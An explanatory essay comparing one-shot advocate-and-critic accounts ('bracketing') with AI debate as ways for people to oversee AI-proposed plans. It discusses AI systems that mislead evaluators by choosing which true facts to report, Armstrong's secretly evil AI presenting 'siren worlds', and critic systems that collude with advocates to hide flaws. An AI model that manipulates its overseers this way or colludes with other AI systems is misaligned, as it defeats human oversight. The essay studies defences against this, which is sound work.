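# Two opposing one-shot accounts of a future compared with interactive AI debate

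## The problem of selective description and the two procedures

When an AI system proposes a plan, it has to describe the future the plan would lead to, and a person approves or rejects the plan based only on that description. Any description short enough to read leaves out nearly all of that future, so whoever chooses what to include has considerable power over the decision. Two procedures aim to limit that power. In bracketing, one AI system writes the most favourable truthful description it can find, another writes the most damaging truthful one, and the person's reactions to the two set the ends of a range. In AI debate, two systems take turns arguing before a person, who picks a winner.

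A city could have almost no crime because cameras and microphones cover every street, stairwell and living room, and software checks the recordings as they come in. One description of this city might say that the last murder happened eleven years ago, children walk home alone after dark, shopkeepers leave their doors unlocked, and the old prison is now a music school. Another might say that every conversation in every home goes to a server that the police can search, couples quarrel in whispers, and officers visit people the software has flagged without being able to explain why it flagged them. Both descriptions are accurate, but most people would probably approve of the city after reading the first and reject it after reading the second.

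Each of these texts is an account, which is a truthful description of a future, limited in length. It is written for the evaluator, the person or AI model that judges the future. The advocate is the system rewarded for raising the evaluator's approval of a future, and the critic is rewarded for lowering it. Approval is a score from 0 to 100 for one future on its own.

If a thousand facts bear on the worth of a future and an account can include only ten, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose them without saying anything false. Human spokesmen also select facts, but developers can train an AI system directly on whether people approve of what it writes, and such a system will search the possible selections for one that wins approval.

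### What a search for good-looking futures finds

*Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (Armstrong, 2014) imagines a superintelligent AI that is secretly evil. Its makers allow it only to design future worlds and show them to human inspectors, along with the steps that would bring each world about, and it must do all this honestly. If the inspectors approve a world, its steps are carried out. The AI can choose only which worlds to show.

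Armstrong thinks that with this freedom alone, the AI would design a "siren world", which the inspectors find irresistible but which hides terrible things at a level of detail they will never reach. It can do so because the inspectors' criteria are much simpler than a whole future. By criteria he means their values and every method they would use to look around, follow up a suspicion or sum up their findings.

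A siren world does not require an evil AI. If such worlds are possible, a search through every possible future for the one that best passes inspection may land on one without anybody having planned it. A more ordinary danger is what Armstrong calls a "marketing world", which arises because the search favours whatever impresses inspectors, without anybody deliberately hiding anything. Such a world may be terrible in every respect that the inspectors do not measure. He illustrates this with two superintelligences that want to score well with an outside observer. One has a population of independent, happy people whom it does not coerce. The other has human-like puppets that do, and appear to feel, whatever it likes. Armstrong leaves open which scores higher, but it is hard to see how the second could score lower. Adding checks does not help much. If futures must pass a summary, then an automated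 test, then a human glance, the search finds ones that pass all three.

One objection is that the best-looking future, though probably not the best one, may still be a better bet than one picked at random from those that look fairly good, if nobody has a better guide than the inspectors' criteria. The answer has to be that looking good takes effort, so a future that looks extremely good has taken that effort from somewhere else, as the puppeteer does. That seems right for very large searches but is much less clear for small ones. For this reason, Armstrong recommends small or half-hearted searches, such as taking the first acceptable world or considering only the 33 million or so futures that follow from 25 yes-or-no decisions. He admits that a search too small to turn up a marketing world may also be too small to turn up a good one.

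In selective description, the system runs the same search over truthful accounts of a fixed future. A reply under Armstrong's post describes a similar case, in which people ask an AI to simulate the consequences of its choice, glance at the result, and then approve or disapprove. If the AI controls what they see, their approval is mostly evidence that the AI knows its evaluators, and only weak evidence about the future.

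Bracketing keeps the strong search for facts and sets a second search against it, rather than copying Armstrong's remedy and giving the evaluator ten facts at random. A single fact in a thousand can ruin a future, and a random sample of ten would miss it 99 times in 100. A critic looking for that fact is far more likely to find it.

### How the bracket works

The procedure starts with one future and its admissible accounts, which are all the truthful texts about that future up to some fixed length. Each admissible account *a* has an approval score *s(a)*, the number from 0 to 100 that the evaluator would give the future after reading *a* and nothing else about it. The people in charge fix a threshold *t* in advance, say 60.

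1. The critic writes an admissible account *c*, trying to make the score as low as possible. The lower end of the bracket is *L = s(c)*.
2. The advocate, working independently, writes an admissible account *d*, trying to make the score as high as possible. The upper end is *U = s(d)*.
3. If *L* is at least *t*, the future is acceptable even on the critic's telling, and the verdict is to approve.
4. If *U* is below *t*, the verdict is to reject.
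5. In every other case the future stays undecided.

Suppose approval of the monitored city is 20 after the critic's account and 85 after the advocate's. With a threshold of 60, the verdict is undecided. Another city has cut crime with street lighting and youth clubs, and the worst the critic can report is high taxes and a poor view of the stars. If approval is still 66 after that account, the verdict is to approve.

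If both systems search perfectly, *L* is the minimum of *s(a)* over all admissible accounts and *U* is the maximum, so every truthful account of the permitted length would score between them. When *L* reaches the threshold, every such account would have won approval, and when *U* falls short of it, none would have. In both cases, selective description did not decide the outcome, which is all the rule guarantees. An evaluator who has bad values, or who cannot grasp what matters in a short text, will still misjudge both accounts.

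Real systems don't search perfectly. A weak critic leaves the score above the true minimum, and a weak advocate leaves it below the true maximum, so the measured bracket can only be too narrow. This is dangerous because a critic that overlooks the microphones in the living rooms may leave the monitored city at 70, and the rule would then approve it. The ends can even cross, with the critic's account winning more approval than the advocate's. At least one search must then have failed, and the sensible verdict is "undecided".

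The bracket also doesn't reflect the proportion of welcome to unwelcome facts. Suppose an evaluator starts at 50, adds 5 points for each welcome fact and subtracts 5 for each unwelcome one, and each account can hold at most six facts. A city with six hundred welcome facts and six unwelcome ones gets a bracket from 20 to 80, and so does a city with those numbers reversed. Nobody judges quite so mechanically, and a single fact such as "no one may leave" can outweigh all the others. Still, an evaluator who judges even roughly this way will leave many futures undecided, including some excellent ones.

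The same evaluator illustrates a gap in the definition. If the critic may submit a blank page, the score stays at 50, so *L* can never exceed 50 and no future can reach a threshold of 60. One fix is to require every account to cover a list of topics. Another is to tell the evaluator who wrote the account. An evaluator who knows that the critic could choose any fact, and chose to complain about the stars, has reason to think well of the city. The score then depends on the author as well as the text, and approval means something slightly different, namely that a determined critic tried and failed to bring the evaluator's score below the threshold.

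None of this fully solves Armstrong's problem. Somebody might use *L* to search through futures and keep the one whose critic makes the weakest case against it. This target is much harder to meet than *U*, since each future has to withstand an opponent's criticism, but a big enough search would still favour futures whose faults do not fit into a short account.

### Separate and joint reading

The definition of *s(a)* requires that the evaluator has read nothing else about the future. It therefore requires separate reading, in which the evaluator who scores one account has not seen the other. This is easy with an AI model, because the operators can run it twice from the same starting point. Human evaluation needs two people, because a person who has read one account cannot forget it before scoring the other. Two groups are better, since with only two people part of the gap between *L* and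 *U* may come from a difference in temperament.

In joint reading, the evaluator sees both accounts together and gives one score. This takes less work and may well produce a better-informed judgement. But because it yields a single score instead of an interval, it doesn't show how far the choice of account could have moved the evaluator.

The joint score also does not have to fall between *L* and *U*, because the two accounts together are longer than any single admissible account. Suppose the advocate reports that the residents vote every year on whether to keep the monitoring and have always kept it, while the critic reports that the system records how each resident votes. The yearly vote is reassuring on its own, but alongside the critic's account it becomes another cause for concern. The joint score could then be lower than the score for the critic's account alone.

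### Debate as proposed in 2018

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a contest between two AI systems as a way to train AI on questions that people cannot judge unaided. The simplest form of the contest has five parts.

1. Both systems receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The systems take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
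4. A human judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which system wins.
5. The game is zero-sum, which means that one system's gain is the other's loss. Each tries to maximise its own probability of winning.

The judge needs an instruction for picking the winner, and the authors suggest wording such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

Irving and colleagues give the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bob is ahead at first because Bali sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side believes that no further statement would change the judge's mind and resigns. It does not stop when the judge feels sure, because a judge may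 feel sure about Bali while forgetting the passport, and then sure about Alaska while unaware of the expedited service. The debaters follow one line of argument instead of listing everything relevant about the two places. If both play well, the outcome of that line is evidence about all the lines they did not follow. Irving and colleagues argue, by analogy with complexity theory, that enough turns would let a limited judge settle questions far too hard for the judge to answer alone.

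The argument for debate depends on what Irving, Christiano and Amodei call the central claim of "AI Safety via Debate", that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They do not claim to have proved it, and they write that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical matter. If it holds, they hope that the best strategy for each system is to tell the truth as convincingly as it can.

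Selective description misleads through the choice of which true details to report, so it differs slightly from lying, and one debate experiment happens to isolate it. Two systems see a picture of a handwritten digit, which is hidden from the judge, a small image classifier. Each system claims that the picture shows a certain digit, and then they take turns revealing single pixels to the judge. They cannot misreport a pixel, but the dishonest player can reveal the ones most likely to mislead. The honest player can respond by choosing its own pixels in light of what the other has revealed so far. In debates held in words, the judge can also have instructions to penalize a statement as misleading once the opponent has shown that it is, whether or not this settles the original question. In bracketing with separate reading, neither system can expose the other's misleading statements, because it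 never learns what the other wrote.

Both procedures need an outside guarantee of truth. An account is admissible only if it is truthful, and somebody has to check that it is. Similarly, people can't usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin is never seen. Irving and colleagues let debaters reveal small pieces of a question or answer that is too large to show whole, but they add that this works only if the revealed pieces cannot be false. Revealing pieces is the natural way to debate an entire future, so the same condition applies there.

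| | Bracketing, separate reading | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| What each system sees | The future, and nothing that the other system writes | The question, both answers and all earlier statements |
| What the evaluator or judge sees | One account at a time, with no knowledge of the other | The whole exchange |
| Number of turns | One account from each system | Several alternating statements, up to a limit |
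| What the evaluator or judge outputs | An approval score for each account, giving *L* and *U* | The winner |
| How each system earns reward | The advocate by a high *U*, the critic by a low *L* | By winning, at the other's expense |

Two differences are not in the table. First, the advocate and the critic have fixed sides, whereas debaters choose what to argue for and may both defend the same answer. Irving and colleagues consider it an advantage of debate that no one is forced to lie. Second, debate is chiefly a training method, and after training it is enough to ask for the answer without the argument. A bracket applies to only one future, so each new future needs two new accounts and two new readings.

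### Wiggle room

*Alignment with argument networks and assessment predictions*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, contains the published idea closest to the width of a bracket. It proposes that AI systems break a long argument into a network of small steps, each of which a reviewer can assess without knowing what the whole argument is for. Other systems predict how human reviewers would respond to each step, and a scoring function turns the predictions into a score for the network. The essay would test the scoring function by asking an AI for the best network it can build for a claim, and then for the best network against the same claim. If both get high scores, the function has "wiggle room", and a high score from it is no reason to believe the claim a network supports.

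The monitored city fails a similar test. When *L* is below the threshold and *U* is at or above it, one system can get the evaluator to approve the future and another can get the same evaluator to refuse it, both using only true statements. When two arguments for contradictory claims both score highly, something is wrong with the scoring, because the claims cannot both be true. But the two accounts of the city are both true, so a wide bracket may mean either that the evaluator is easy to sway or that the city is very good in some ways and very bad in others, and the width alone doesn't show which.

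The essay also gives a reason to distrust a narrow result. Someone designing a scoring function could remove its wiggle room by making it reward only the conclusions they favour. Similarly, an evaluator who gives every future 75 regardless of the account will produce a bracket of zero width and approve everything. The test also works only if the AI tries equally hard on both sides, which is the lazy critic problem again. The essay leaves how to ensure this as an exercise for the reader.

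The essay's author knew of no equivalent mechanism in debate, but disclaimed full knowledge of the subject. This claim may be slightly too strong. In a passage the essay quotes, Irving and colleagues suggest asking the judge's opinion after different statements, and treat it as a sign of failure if each new statement still swings the judge to the other side at the end. This also measures how far a judge will move, but within one exchange, where each statement responds to the previous one.

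Bracketing as a whole, with its two independent accounts, separate readings and three-way rule, seems not to have been published or tested. Its parts are familiar: systems with opposed rewards, absolute scores, a fixed threshold, and the practice of arguing both sides to see whether the judge can resist. Whether they work together is an open question, and evidence about any one of them bears on it only indirectly.

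## Independent accounts: two separate optimisations instead of a contest

When the accounts are read separately, the advocate and the critic do not compete. The advocate's reward depends on *U* alone and the critic's on *L* alone, and each of these scores comes from a single account. Each system therefore has an ordinary search problem, and neither gains anything by predicting what the other will write. Because neither system's reward depends on the other's choice, this is not a game in the sense of game theory.

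Unlike in debate, the two rewards do not cancel out. If the advocate earns *U* and the critic earns −*L*, together they earn *U* − *L*, the width of the bracket. Both therefore benefit from an evaluator who is easy to sway and from a vivid style that moves the evaluator further.

The lack of a contest matters most for false claims. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) model a debate in which the debaters reveal facts about a world. They assume that every claim is true, because an opponent can point out a lie for the judge to test and penalise, so debaters gain nothing by lying. The judge in their model can check only one fact per debate, but one is enough if the opponent knows which claim is false. When the accounts are read separately, no opponent points out the false claim. If an account makes ten claims, one of them false, and a checker picks one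 at random, the checker catches the lie one time in ten. To deter the lie, the penalty then has to be more than ten times what the lie gains, or somebody has to check every claim.

Joint reading does create a game, because the advocate and the critic try to move the same score in opposite directions. Each moves once, at the same time, without seeing the other's move. Irving and colleagues consider a variant of debate with simultaneous statements, so that neither side gains an advantage from the speaking order, but they warn that it may be noisier or harder to learn. Debaters in that variant still see all the earlier statements, and joint reading of two independent accounts is the same variant stopped after one step, before there are any earlier statements to see.

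### A future with six features

Suppose six features of a future matter to the evaluator. Approval starts at 50, and each feature the evaluator reads about adds its value: +20, +15, +10, −25, −10 or −5. An evaluator who knew all six would end at 55. Each account must contain exactly *k* features, and when the evaluator reads both accounts together, a feature that appears in both counts once.

| *k* | *L* | *U* | Width | Joint score | *L* if the critic overlooks the −25 |
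|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 70 | 45 | 45 | 40 |
| 2 | 15 | 85 | 70 | 50 | 35 |
| 3 | 10 | 95 | 85 | 55 | 45 |
| 4 | 20 | 90 | 70 | 55 | 60 |
| 5 | 35 | 80 | 45 | 55 | 80 |
| 6 | 55 | 55 | 0 | 55 | – |

Longer accounts widen the bracket at first, then narrow it. Up to three features, each system can add something that helps its side. From the fourth on, the advocate has only bad features left to report and the critic has only good ones, until at six the accounts have the same content. Allowing longer accounts may well make the verdict less clear, unless they are long enough to cover nearly everything.

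The narrowing also depends on requiring each account to contain *exactly* *k* features. If an account could contain up to *k* features, both systems would stop at three, and the bracket would stay at [10, 95] however large *k* was.

When the evaluator reads both accounts at *k* = 3, the score is already 55, the same as under full disclosure, even though neither system responds to the other. The critic reports the three bad features and the advocate reports the three good ones, so the evaluator learns all six. Although the score depends on both texts, each system's best choice here is the same whatever the other does. Guessing what the opponent will report helps only when the value of a feature depends on which other features the evaluator knows about.

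This number can also be calculated from the two separate scores, without the joint reading. The advocate's account raises the starting 50 by 45 points to 95, and the critic's lowers it by 40 to 10, so the joint score is 95 + 10 − 50 = 55. This works only because the effects of the features add up and the two accounts do not overlap. A real evaluator's scores are unlikely to combine this simply.

### Which errors come from which system

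Approval is based on *L* alone, so soundness depends on the critic finding the real flaw and explaining it in the space allowed.

The last column of the table gives the lower end when the critic overlooks the worst feature. With a threshold of 60, this future is slightly bad, because a fully informed evaluator would score it at 55. With three features per account, *L* is 45 instead of 10, and the future stays undecided. With four, the critic has to include good news, *L* is 60, and the rule approves. With five, the critic reports everything except the −25, as the advocate does, and the bracket shrinks to the single point 80. Someone who saw only the scores would find this row the most reassuring in the table. Requiring a set number of features stops the critic from submitting an empty account, but it also means that one oversight can be enough to approve a bad future.

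In bracketing, a strong advocate can't get a bad future approved. The critic has to be able to find the future's flaws, which means being a match for the designer if the designer hid them, but it doesn't have to be as strong as the advocate. In debate, by contrast, Irving and colleagues want the two debaters to be about equally strong, because one that is too strong may tell lies the other cannot refute.

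The advocate's account mostly serves to show whether a future that has failed to win approval is bad or merely disputed. Suppose the critic's account leaves approval at 20. If the advocate's account gets approval to only 35, people can drop the plan, but if it gets approval to 85, the plan may deserve more consideration. A weak advocate makes disputed futures look plainly bad. But if the people in charge treat "undecided" as a refusal, the advocate has no effect on which plans go ahead, except in the occasional case where the critic's account leaves approval higher than the advocate's does.

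Lies do little harm to soundness, because a lying critic pushes *L* down, a lying advocate pushes *U* up, and neither can turn a refusal into an approval. A lying critic does destroy completeness, because it can block any future by inventing a massacre. A critic that reports only true facts but selects them unfairly does the same on a smaller scale. With a threshold of 50, the six-feature future counts as good, but three true complaints hold its *L* at 10, so it is refused.

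However, this safety lasts only as long as the evaluator believes the critic. An evaluator who has learned that critics make things up, and so halves the weight of every complaint, would score the same future at 30 after the same three complaints, but would also discount a real disaster by half. An outside check on truthfulness therefore helps protect soundness, because it gives the evaluator a reason to take the critic seriously.

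A critic that colludes with the advocate looks like a weak critic, because it fills its account with harmless complaints and *L* stays high. Irving and colleagues worry that debaters would collude if both could earn reward for seeming honest, and Kovařík and Carey describe the bargain as "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me". Reading the accounts separately gives the critic no reason to accept this bargain, since it loses reward by holding back a flaw and nothing the advocate writes can make up the loss.

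Collusion would have to come from some goal outside the reward. For example, two copies of one model might both want a plan to go ahead, and each could work out on its own that the critic should keep quiet about the flaw. Keeping the copies apart would not prevent this. A better defence is to use several critics and take the lowest score as *L*, since only one critic needs to report the flaw. If three critics each fail to report it 30% of the time, independently, all three fail in less than 3% of cases. But copies of the same model are far from independent, so the extra critics should be different models, preferably from different developers.

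### Disclosure by interested parties

Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1980s. In their disclosure models, a "sender" with a stake in a decision can hold evidence back but cannot fake it, the same condition that bracketing puts on accounts. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) asked whether competition between such senders brings out all the relevant information. They found that competition may not be needed if the reader is strategically sophisticated and knows which variables are relevant and what the senders want.

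The usual explanation is an argument called unravelling. Suppose a future's worth is a whole number from 1 to 10, and the advocate could prove the number but stays silent. An advocate with a 10 would have proved it, so the reader concludes that this future is worth 9 at most. But then an advocate with a 9 would rather prove it than have the reader group it with worse futures. The same reasoning applies to each lower number in turn, until the reader concludes that a silent advocate's future is worth 1.

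Unravelling doesn't work on a described future, because an account has room for perhaps ten facts out of a thousand and the reader can't conclude much from the absence of any one of the others. In *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) block the argument differently. They assume that some senders have no evidence, so a silent sender isn't always hiding something.

Milgrom and Roberts find that competition between senders is not generally enough to protect a reader who is unsophisticated or badly informed. But if the senders' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce, or even eliminate, the reader's need for sophistication and for prior knowledge of the relevant variables. The economists Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise the underlying result as saying that full revelation is the only equilibrium if in every state of the world there is a sender who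 wants that state known.

*A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) works through a case with two senders and two possible actions (here "approve" and "reject"), which is close to a verdict on a future. A number θ is positive when approval is right and negative when it is wrong. One sender wants approval even for slightly bad futures and, alone, may win it for some of them. With a second sender who wants rejection whenever θ is negative, the reader takes the right action in every state except possibly θ = 0, because there is always a sender who wants the right action and can prove that it is right.

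An advocate and a critic have opposed interests because their developers reward them that way, but two other conditions of the model fail. The model assumes that a sender can show the reader the entire state, which no short account can do. It also assumes that the reader considers both senders' evidence before acting. This holds in joint reading, but in separate reading the evaluator faces a single sender twice, and a naive reader has no protection against a single sender. The three-way rule therefore has to supply the scepticism from outside, by giving the advocate's account no weight in an approval, however moving the account is.

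Separate reading does have one advantage over joint reading in this literature. Kartik and colleagues show that when senders lose something by disclosing evidence, adding a sender makes the existing ones disclose less, and the reader can end up worse off even if the new sender has the opposite bias. In their model, a sender who stays silent to avoid that loss leaves the reader with a belief that is too unfavourable to the sender. The sender expects the other's evidence to correct part of this, so disclosing becomes less worthwhile. Under separate reading, a critic that has to use computation to find each fact can't count on such a correction. If senders instead lose something by concealing evidence, for instance because developers fine a system for omissions that come to light later, the effect reverses and each sender makes the other disclose more.

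In the model by Kartik and colleagues, when neither disclosing nor concealing evidence has a cost, each sender discloses exactly what it would have disclosed alone, even though the reader sees both messages. The model assumes that the senders' evidence is independent given the state, and that each sender's payoff changes linearly with the reader's belief. Two AI systems that study the same simulated future fit the first assumption poorly because they have the same evidence. Kartik and colleagues note that senders with perfectly correlated evidence affect each other even when messages have no cost.

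### Feature debates

Kovařík and Carey's model is closer to the case of a described future because it limits how much the judge can take in. A world *w* is an infinite list of features, each a number between 0 and 1. The debate is about a number *f(w)*, also between 0 and 1, which could measure how good a future is. Two debaters who know the world each state an answer and then take turns revealing features, *N* each. The judge's final belief is the average of *f* over all the worlds that fit the revealed features, weighted by their prior probability. A debater does better the closer this belief is to its own answer, relative to its distance from the opponent's. The judge treats the revealed features as if they had turned up by chance, although the debaters selected them.

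If *f* depends on at most *N* features, optimal debaters give the true answer, because either of them can reveal everything relevant without help. This argument doesn't depend on replies, so it also applies to one-shot accounts that are read jointly. If a single account can hold every relevant feature, either system can force the joint score to its full-disclosure value, whatever the other writes. Separate reading lacks this benefit because neither system is optimised for an accurate score. The advocate always aims for 100 and the critic for 0, whereas a debater can choose the true answer and benefit when the judge believes it.

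A second favourable result applies when features are independent pieces of evidence for or against a claim. Each debater then reveals the strongest evidence for its own side, and the order makes no difference. The evidence adds up in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the claim is true to the probability that it is false. The six-feature example uses approval points instead, but the pattern is the same. The judge's error is the difference between the evidence the two sides leave out. With one feature each, the advocate leaves out +15 and +10 and the critic leaves out −10 and −5, so the joint score of 45 is 10 points below the score of 55 from all six features.

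Kovařík and Carey also use the weakest feature in each account to bound the values of the missing ones. The critic has shown −25 and −10, and the advocate +20 and +15. A reader who knows that both chose their strongest features can infer that each missing one lies between −10 and +15. If the reader also knows that two are missing, full disclosure would move the joint score of 50 to somewhere between 30 and 80, which is narrower than the bracket of [15, 85]. With a thousand features and ten in each account, 980 are missing, and this kind of inference is nearly useless.

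The error guarantee improves if a few features matter much more than the rest. In another version of the model, each argument reveals one binary digit of one feature, and each feature can affect the answer at most half as much as the one before. After 16 rounds, the error is at most a sixteenth of the largest difference the model allows between any two worlds. In the proof, one debater reveals the important digits in a fixed order regardless of what the opponent does, so this guarantee does not need replies either.

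All three results therefore also hold for two accounts written independently and read together. This is probably largely because a reply in the model can only reveal one more feature. Feature debates leave out high-level claims, which an opponent can challenge until the dispute comes down to something the judge can check. Kovařík and Carey themselves think such claims are critical to the success of debate.

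The unfavourable results apply to described futures more directly. If *f* depends on just one more feature than a debater can reveal, the error can be as large as possible. Suppose a future is acceptable only if all twenty of its safeguards hold, and they all do. With ten turns, the honest debater can show that ten hold, while the dishonest one talks about other things. A judge who gives each remaining safeguard an even chance will put the probability that all twenty hold at 1 in 1,024. By contrast, a single fact would be enough to show that a safeguard had failed. For bracketing, this asymmetry is good for soundness but very bad for completeness. A sceptical reader of the kind Milgrom and Roberts describe could do better by inferring from the critic's silence that no safeguard had failed, but this inference is only as reliable as the critic's search.

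Another example in Kovařík and Carey leads to a bracket that is narrow but useless. Let *f* be 1 if an odd number of the relevant features have the value 1, and 0 otherwise. If each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the judge's estimate stays at one half until the last relevant feature is revealed. Under separate reading, accounts too short to list all the relevant features would leave *L* and *U* both at 50, even though the future's true score is either 0 or 100.

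A described future has most trouble meeting the condition that somebody can check the evidence. The judge in a feature debate can inspect any feature of the world. But a claim that the last murder in a city happened eleven years ago is a prediction if nobody has built the city yet. A checker can compare the account with the simulation or forecast behind it to catch a system that misreports its source. If the forecast is wrong, however, both accounts can pass the check, and even a perfect critic will miss a flaw that the forecast leaves out.

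## Approving one future versus choosing between two answers

The evaluator's scores can be too high even if both systems search perfectly and the forecast is right. Suppose the threshold is 60 and the evaluator scores every future five points too high. If the bracket comes out at [62, 70], the rule approves the future because the lower end is above the threshold. With accurate scores, the bracket would have been [57, 65] and the verdict "undecided", so the approval was wrong.

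The mistake doesn't show in the width of the bracket, which is 8 in both cases because the extra five points are in both ends and cancel in the subtraction. Adding readers who share the generosity doesn't help either, since the average of a hundred such readers is still five points too high. Shared generosity therefore damages soundness. If readers are all too harsh, completeness suffers instead, because marking everything down by five turns a deserved [62, 70] into [57, 65] and leaves a good future undecided.

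### What a comparison cancels

Write the evaluator's score as *v + b*, where *v* is the score an unbiased evaluator would give after the same account and *b* is the bias. To approve one future, the evaluator asks whether *v + b* is at least *t*, and every point of *b* counts. To choose between two futures, the evaluator asks whether *v₁ + b₁* is greater than *v₂ + b₂*, which is the same as asking whether

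*v₁ − v₂ > b₂ − b₁*.

If the evaluator is equally generous to both futures, the right-hand side is zero and the better future wins, however generous the evaluator is. How the evaluator uses the scale doesn't matter either. Someone who keeps all their scores between 40 and 60 will still put two futures in the right order, although the same habit would make any bracket look narrow.

Comparing two futures doesn't cancel a bias towards one of them. If only one has gardens, an evaluator who is charmed by gardens will give it extra points, and all of those points count in the comparison. If the two futures are nearly equal in merit, a very small bias is enough to decide between them. When an evaluator judges a single future against a fixed threshold, a small bias changes the verdict only if the score was already close to the threshold.

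Debate relies on comparison, so its judge needs no calibrated scale.

### A winner among bad options

Comparison fails in a different way when all the options are bad. Suppose a famine kills a tenth of the population in one future and a fifth in another, and the futures deserve scores of 8 and 4. The first rightly wins the comparison, but nobody should approve it. A threshold of 60 would reject both, even if the evaluator scored each fifty points too high.

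Sometimes people have to choose the better of two bad options. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) gives the example of a driver whose brakes have failed and who must swerve left or right to avoid an obstacle. But Irving and Askell think long-term decisions usually have a safe fallback, which is to wait, gather more information and deliberate further. An "undecided" bracket leads to the same fallback. Debate can too, if "neither" is an allowed answer or the judge may declare a tie. Irving and Askell allow ties and expect many between strong debaters if truth-telling wins, because a debater who contradicts a true statement would lose.

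Language models that act as judges rarely declare a tie between two answers. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave four open-weight models pairs of answers that followed the same machine-checkable formatting instructions equally well. One answer in each pair was more assertive, wordier or more flattering, but the judges were supposed to consider only the formatting. They declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases when they compared the two answers, but gave identical scores in 85% to 93% of cases when they scored each answer alone from 1 to 7.

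In a second test, Tripathi and colleagues took pairs of ordinary chatbot answers, noted which one the judge preferred, and had another model rewrite the other in one of the three styles without changing its content. The judges switched to the rewritten answer about 35% of the time when they compared the two answers, but only about 9% of the time when they scored each separately. This fits the inequality above, because the rewriting adds a few points to *b* on one side only, and nothing else decides a comparison between similar answers.

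Part of the difference may be explained by the judges having had a slight preference all along that the seven-point scale was too coarse to show. But in a third test, one answer really was worse, because it broke at least one of its three formatting instructions. When that answer had an assertive tone, the two larger judges picked the better answer much less often in direct comparisons, especially if the worse one broke only one or two instructions. Their separate scores remained about as accurate as before.

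*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gives evidence that such choices can be unstable. When two judges scored answers separately, the average difference between two answers' scores was 0.19 points out of 10 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Neither judge scored one set of answers significantly higher than the other. Both still picked winners when they had to choose, but on many questions where the scores were almost equal, they picked a different winner when asked again.

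### Evidence in favour of comparison

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, comes to nearly the opposite conclusion from a different measurement. He collected 350,000 judgements in which nine AI judges scored the answers of dozens of AI systems from 0 to 5, and asked how reliably the scores could tell the systems apart. He splits each score into parts. One part reflects how good the system is, another how generous the judge is overall, and a third, the interaction, how much this judge happens to like this system in particular. Overall generosity cancels when a judge ranks systems, but the interaction does not. With one judge and an unlimited number of test questions, the reliability of the ranking approaches

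*σ²(system) / (σ²(system) + σ²(interaction))*,

where σ² is the variance of each part. The value is 1 if the judge has no favourites. More questions can't raise this ceiling, because a judge with a favourite favours it on every question, whereas more judges can.

When judges scored each answer separately, the ceiling was between 0.60 and 0.79 on four sets of questions, or between 0.80 and 0.93 when Anand kept only the six current-generation judges. When four judges instead chose between each system's answer and one fixed baseline system's answer, the ceiling rose to 0.986. That figure comes from only 11 systems, with an uncertainty interval from 0.934 to 1. Comparison also introduced an order bias, as a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Showing every pair in both orders balances this out.

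The two results are compatible. Anand measured whether judges agree with one another, and judges who all favor assertive prose will agree closely. His systems also differed widely in ability, while Tripathi and colleagues chose answers of equal quality. Judges therefore seem to choose well when the options differ widely in quality, but arbitrarily when they are close. Picking the wrong one of two nearly equal futures does little harm, unless neither should go ahead.

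The ceilings for separate scores are too high for approval. Anand's formula leaves out the judge's overall generosity, which is right for a ranking. But a verdict against a fixed threshold also depends on generosity, so "approve" or "reject" must be less reliable than the ranking whenever judges differ in generosity. The formula also can't measure generosity that all the judges share, because it doesn't show up in their disagreements.

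Better instructions can make separate scores much more reliable. On one set of questions, Anand replaced his general scoring guide with the benchmark's own, which uses a 1-to-10 scale and gives reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. The number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 fell from 18 to 3. A described future has no reference answer, but the people in charge could give the evaluator examples of futures they would score at 40, 60 and 80.

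### Approval as a series of debates

Two systems can also debate an absolute score. "Does this future deserve at least 60?" is a yes-or-no question, so each system can give an answer and argue for it. If the operators only need to decide whether to approve the future, one debate at the threshold is enough. To find the score itself, they can use each debate to halve the range of possible scores. There are 101 whole numbers from 0 to 100, and seven yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2⁷ = 128 possibilities, so seven debates are enough. For a future that deserves 66, the debates might go as follows.

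| Debate | Question | Answer | Scores still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At least 50? | Yes | 50–100 |
| 2 | At least 75? | No | 50–74 |
| 3 | At least 62? | Yes | 62–74 |
| 4 | At least 68? | No | 62–67 |
| 5 | At least 65? | Yes | 65–67 |
| 6 | At least 66? | Yes | 66–67 |
| 7 | At least 67? | No | 66 |

If each debate gives the right answer 90% of the time, independently, all seven are right only 48% of the time. But most of the likely errors are small. A judge is most likely to go wrong on "at least 67?", where a mistake changes the score by only one point. A wrong answer to the first question would be much worse, because the score could then be at most 49.

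Halving the range takes few debates, but it never reveals that a judge is inconsistent, because each new question falls inside the range that the earlier answers left open. Nine debates, at 10, 20 and so on up to 90, could reveal this. If a judge decides that a future merits at least 70 but not at least 60, the operators know that at least one of those decisions is wrong, even if they don't know the right score.

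Like joint reading, the series ends in one number rather than an interval. It doesn't remove the evaluator's generosity either. A judge who is five points too generous will tend to agree that a future worth 57 merits at least 60, because they are still comparing it with a standard in their own head. A panel of such judges can't correct the error by voting. Irving and Askell note that majority votes can strengthen judgement that is slightly better than chance, but make slightly bad judgement worse. With eleven independent judges, the majority is right about 75% of the time if each judge is right 60% of the time, but only about 25% of the time if each is right 40% of the time, as they might be when they share a bias and the case is close.

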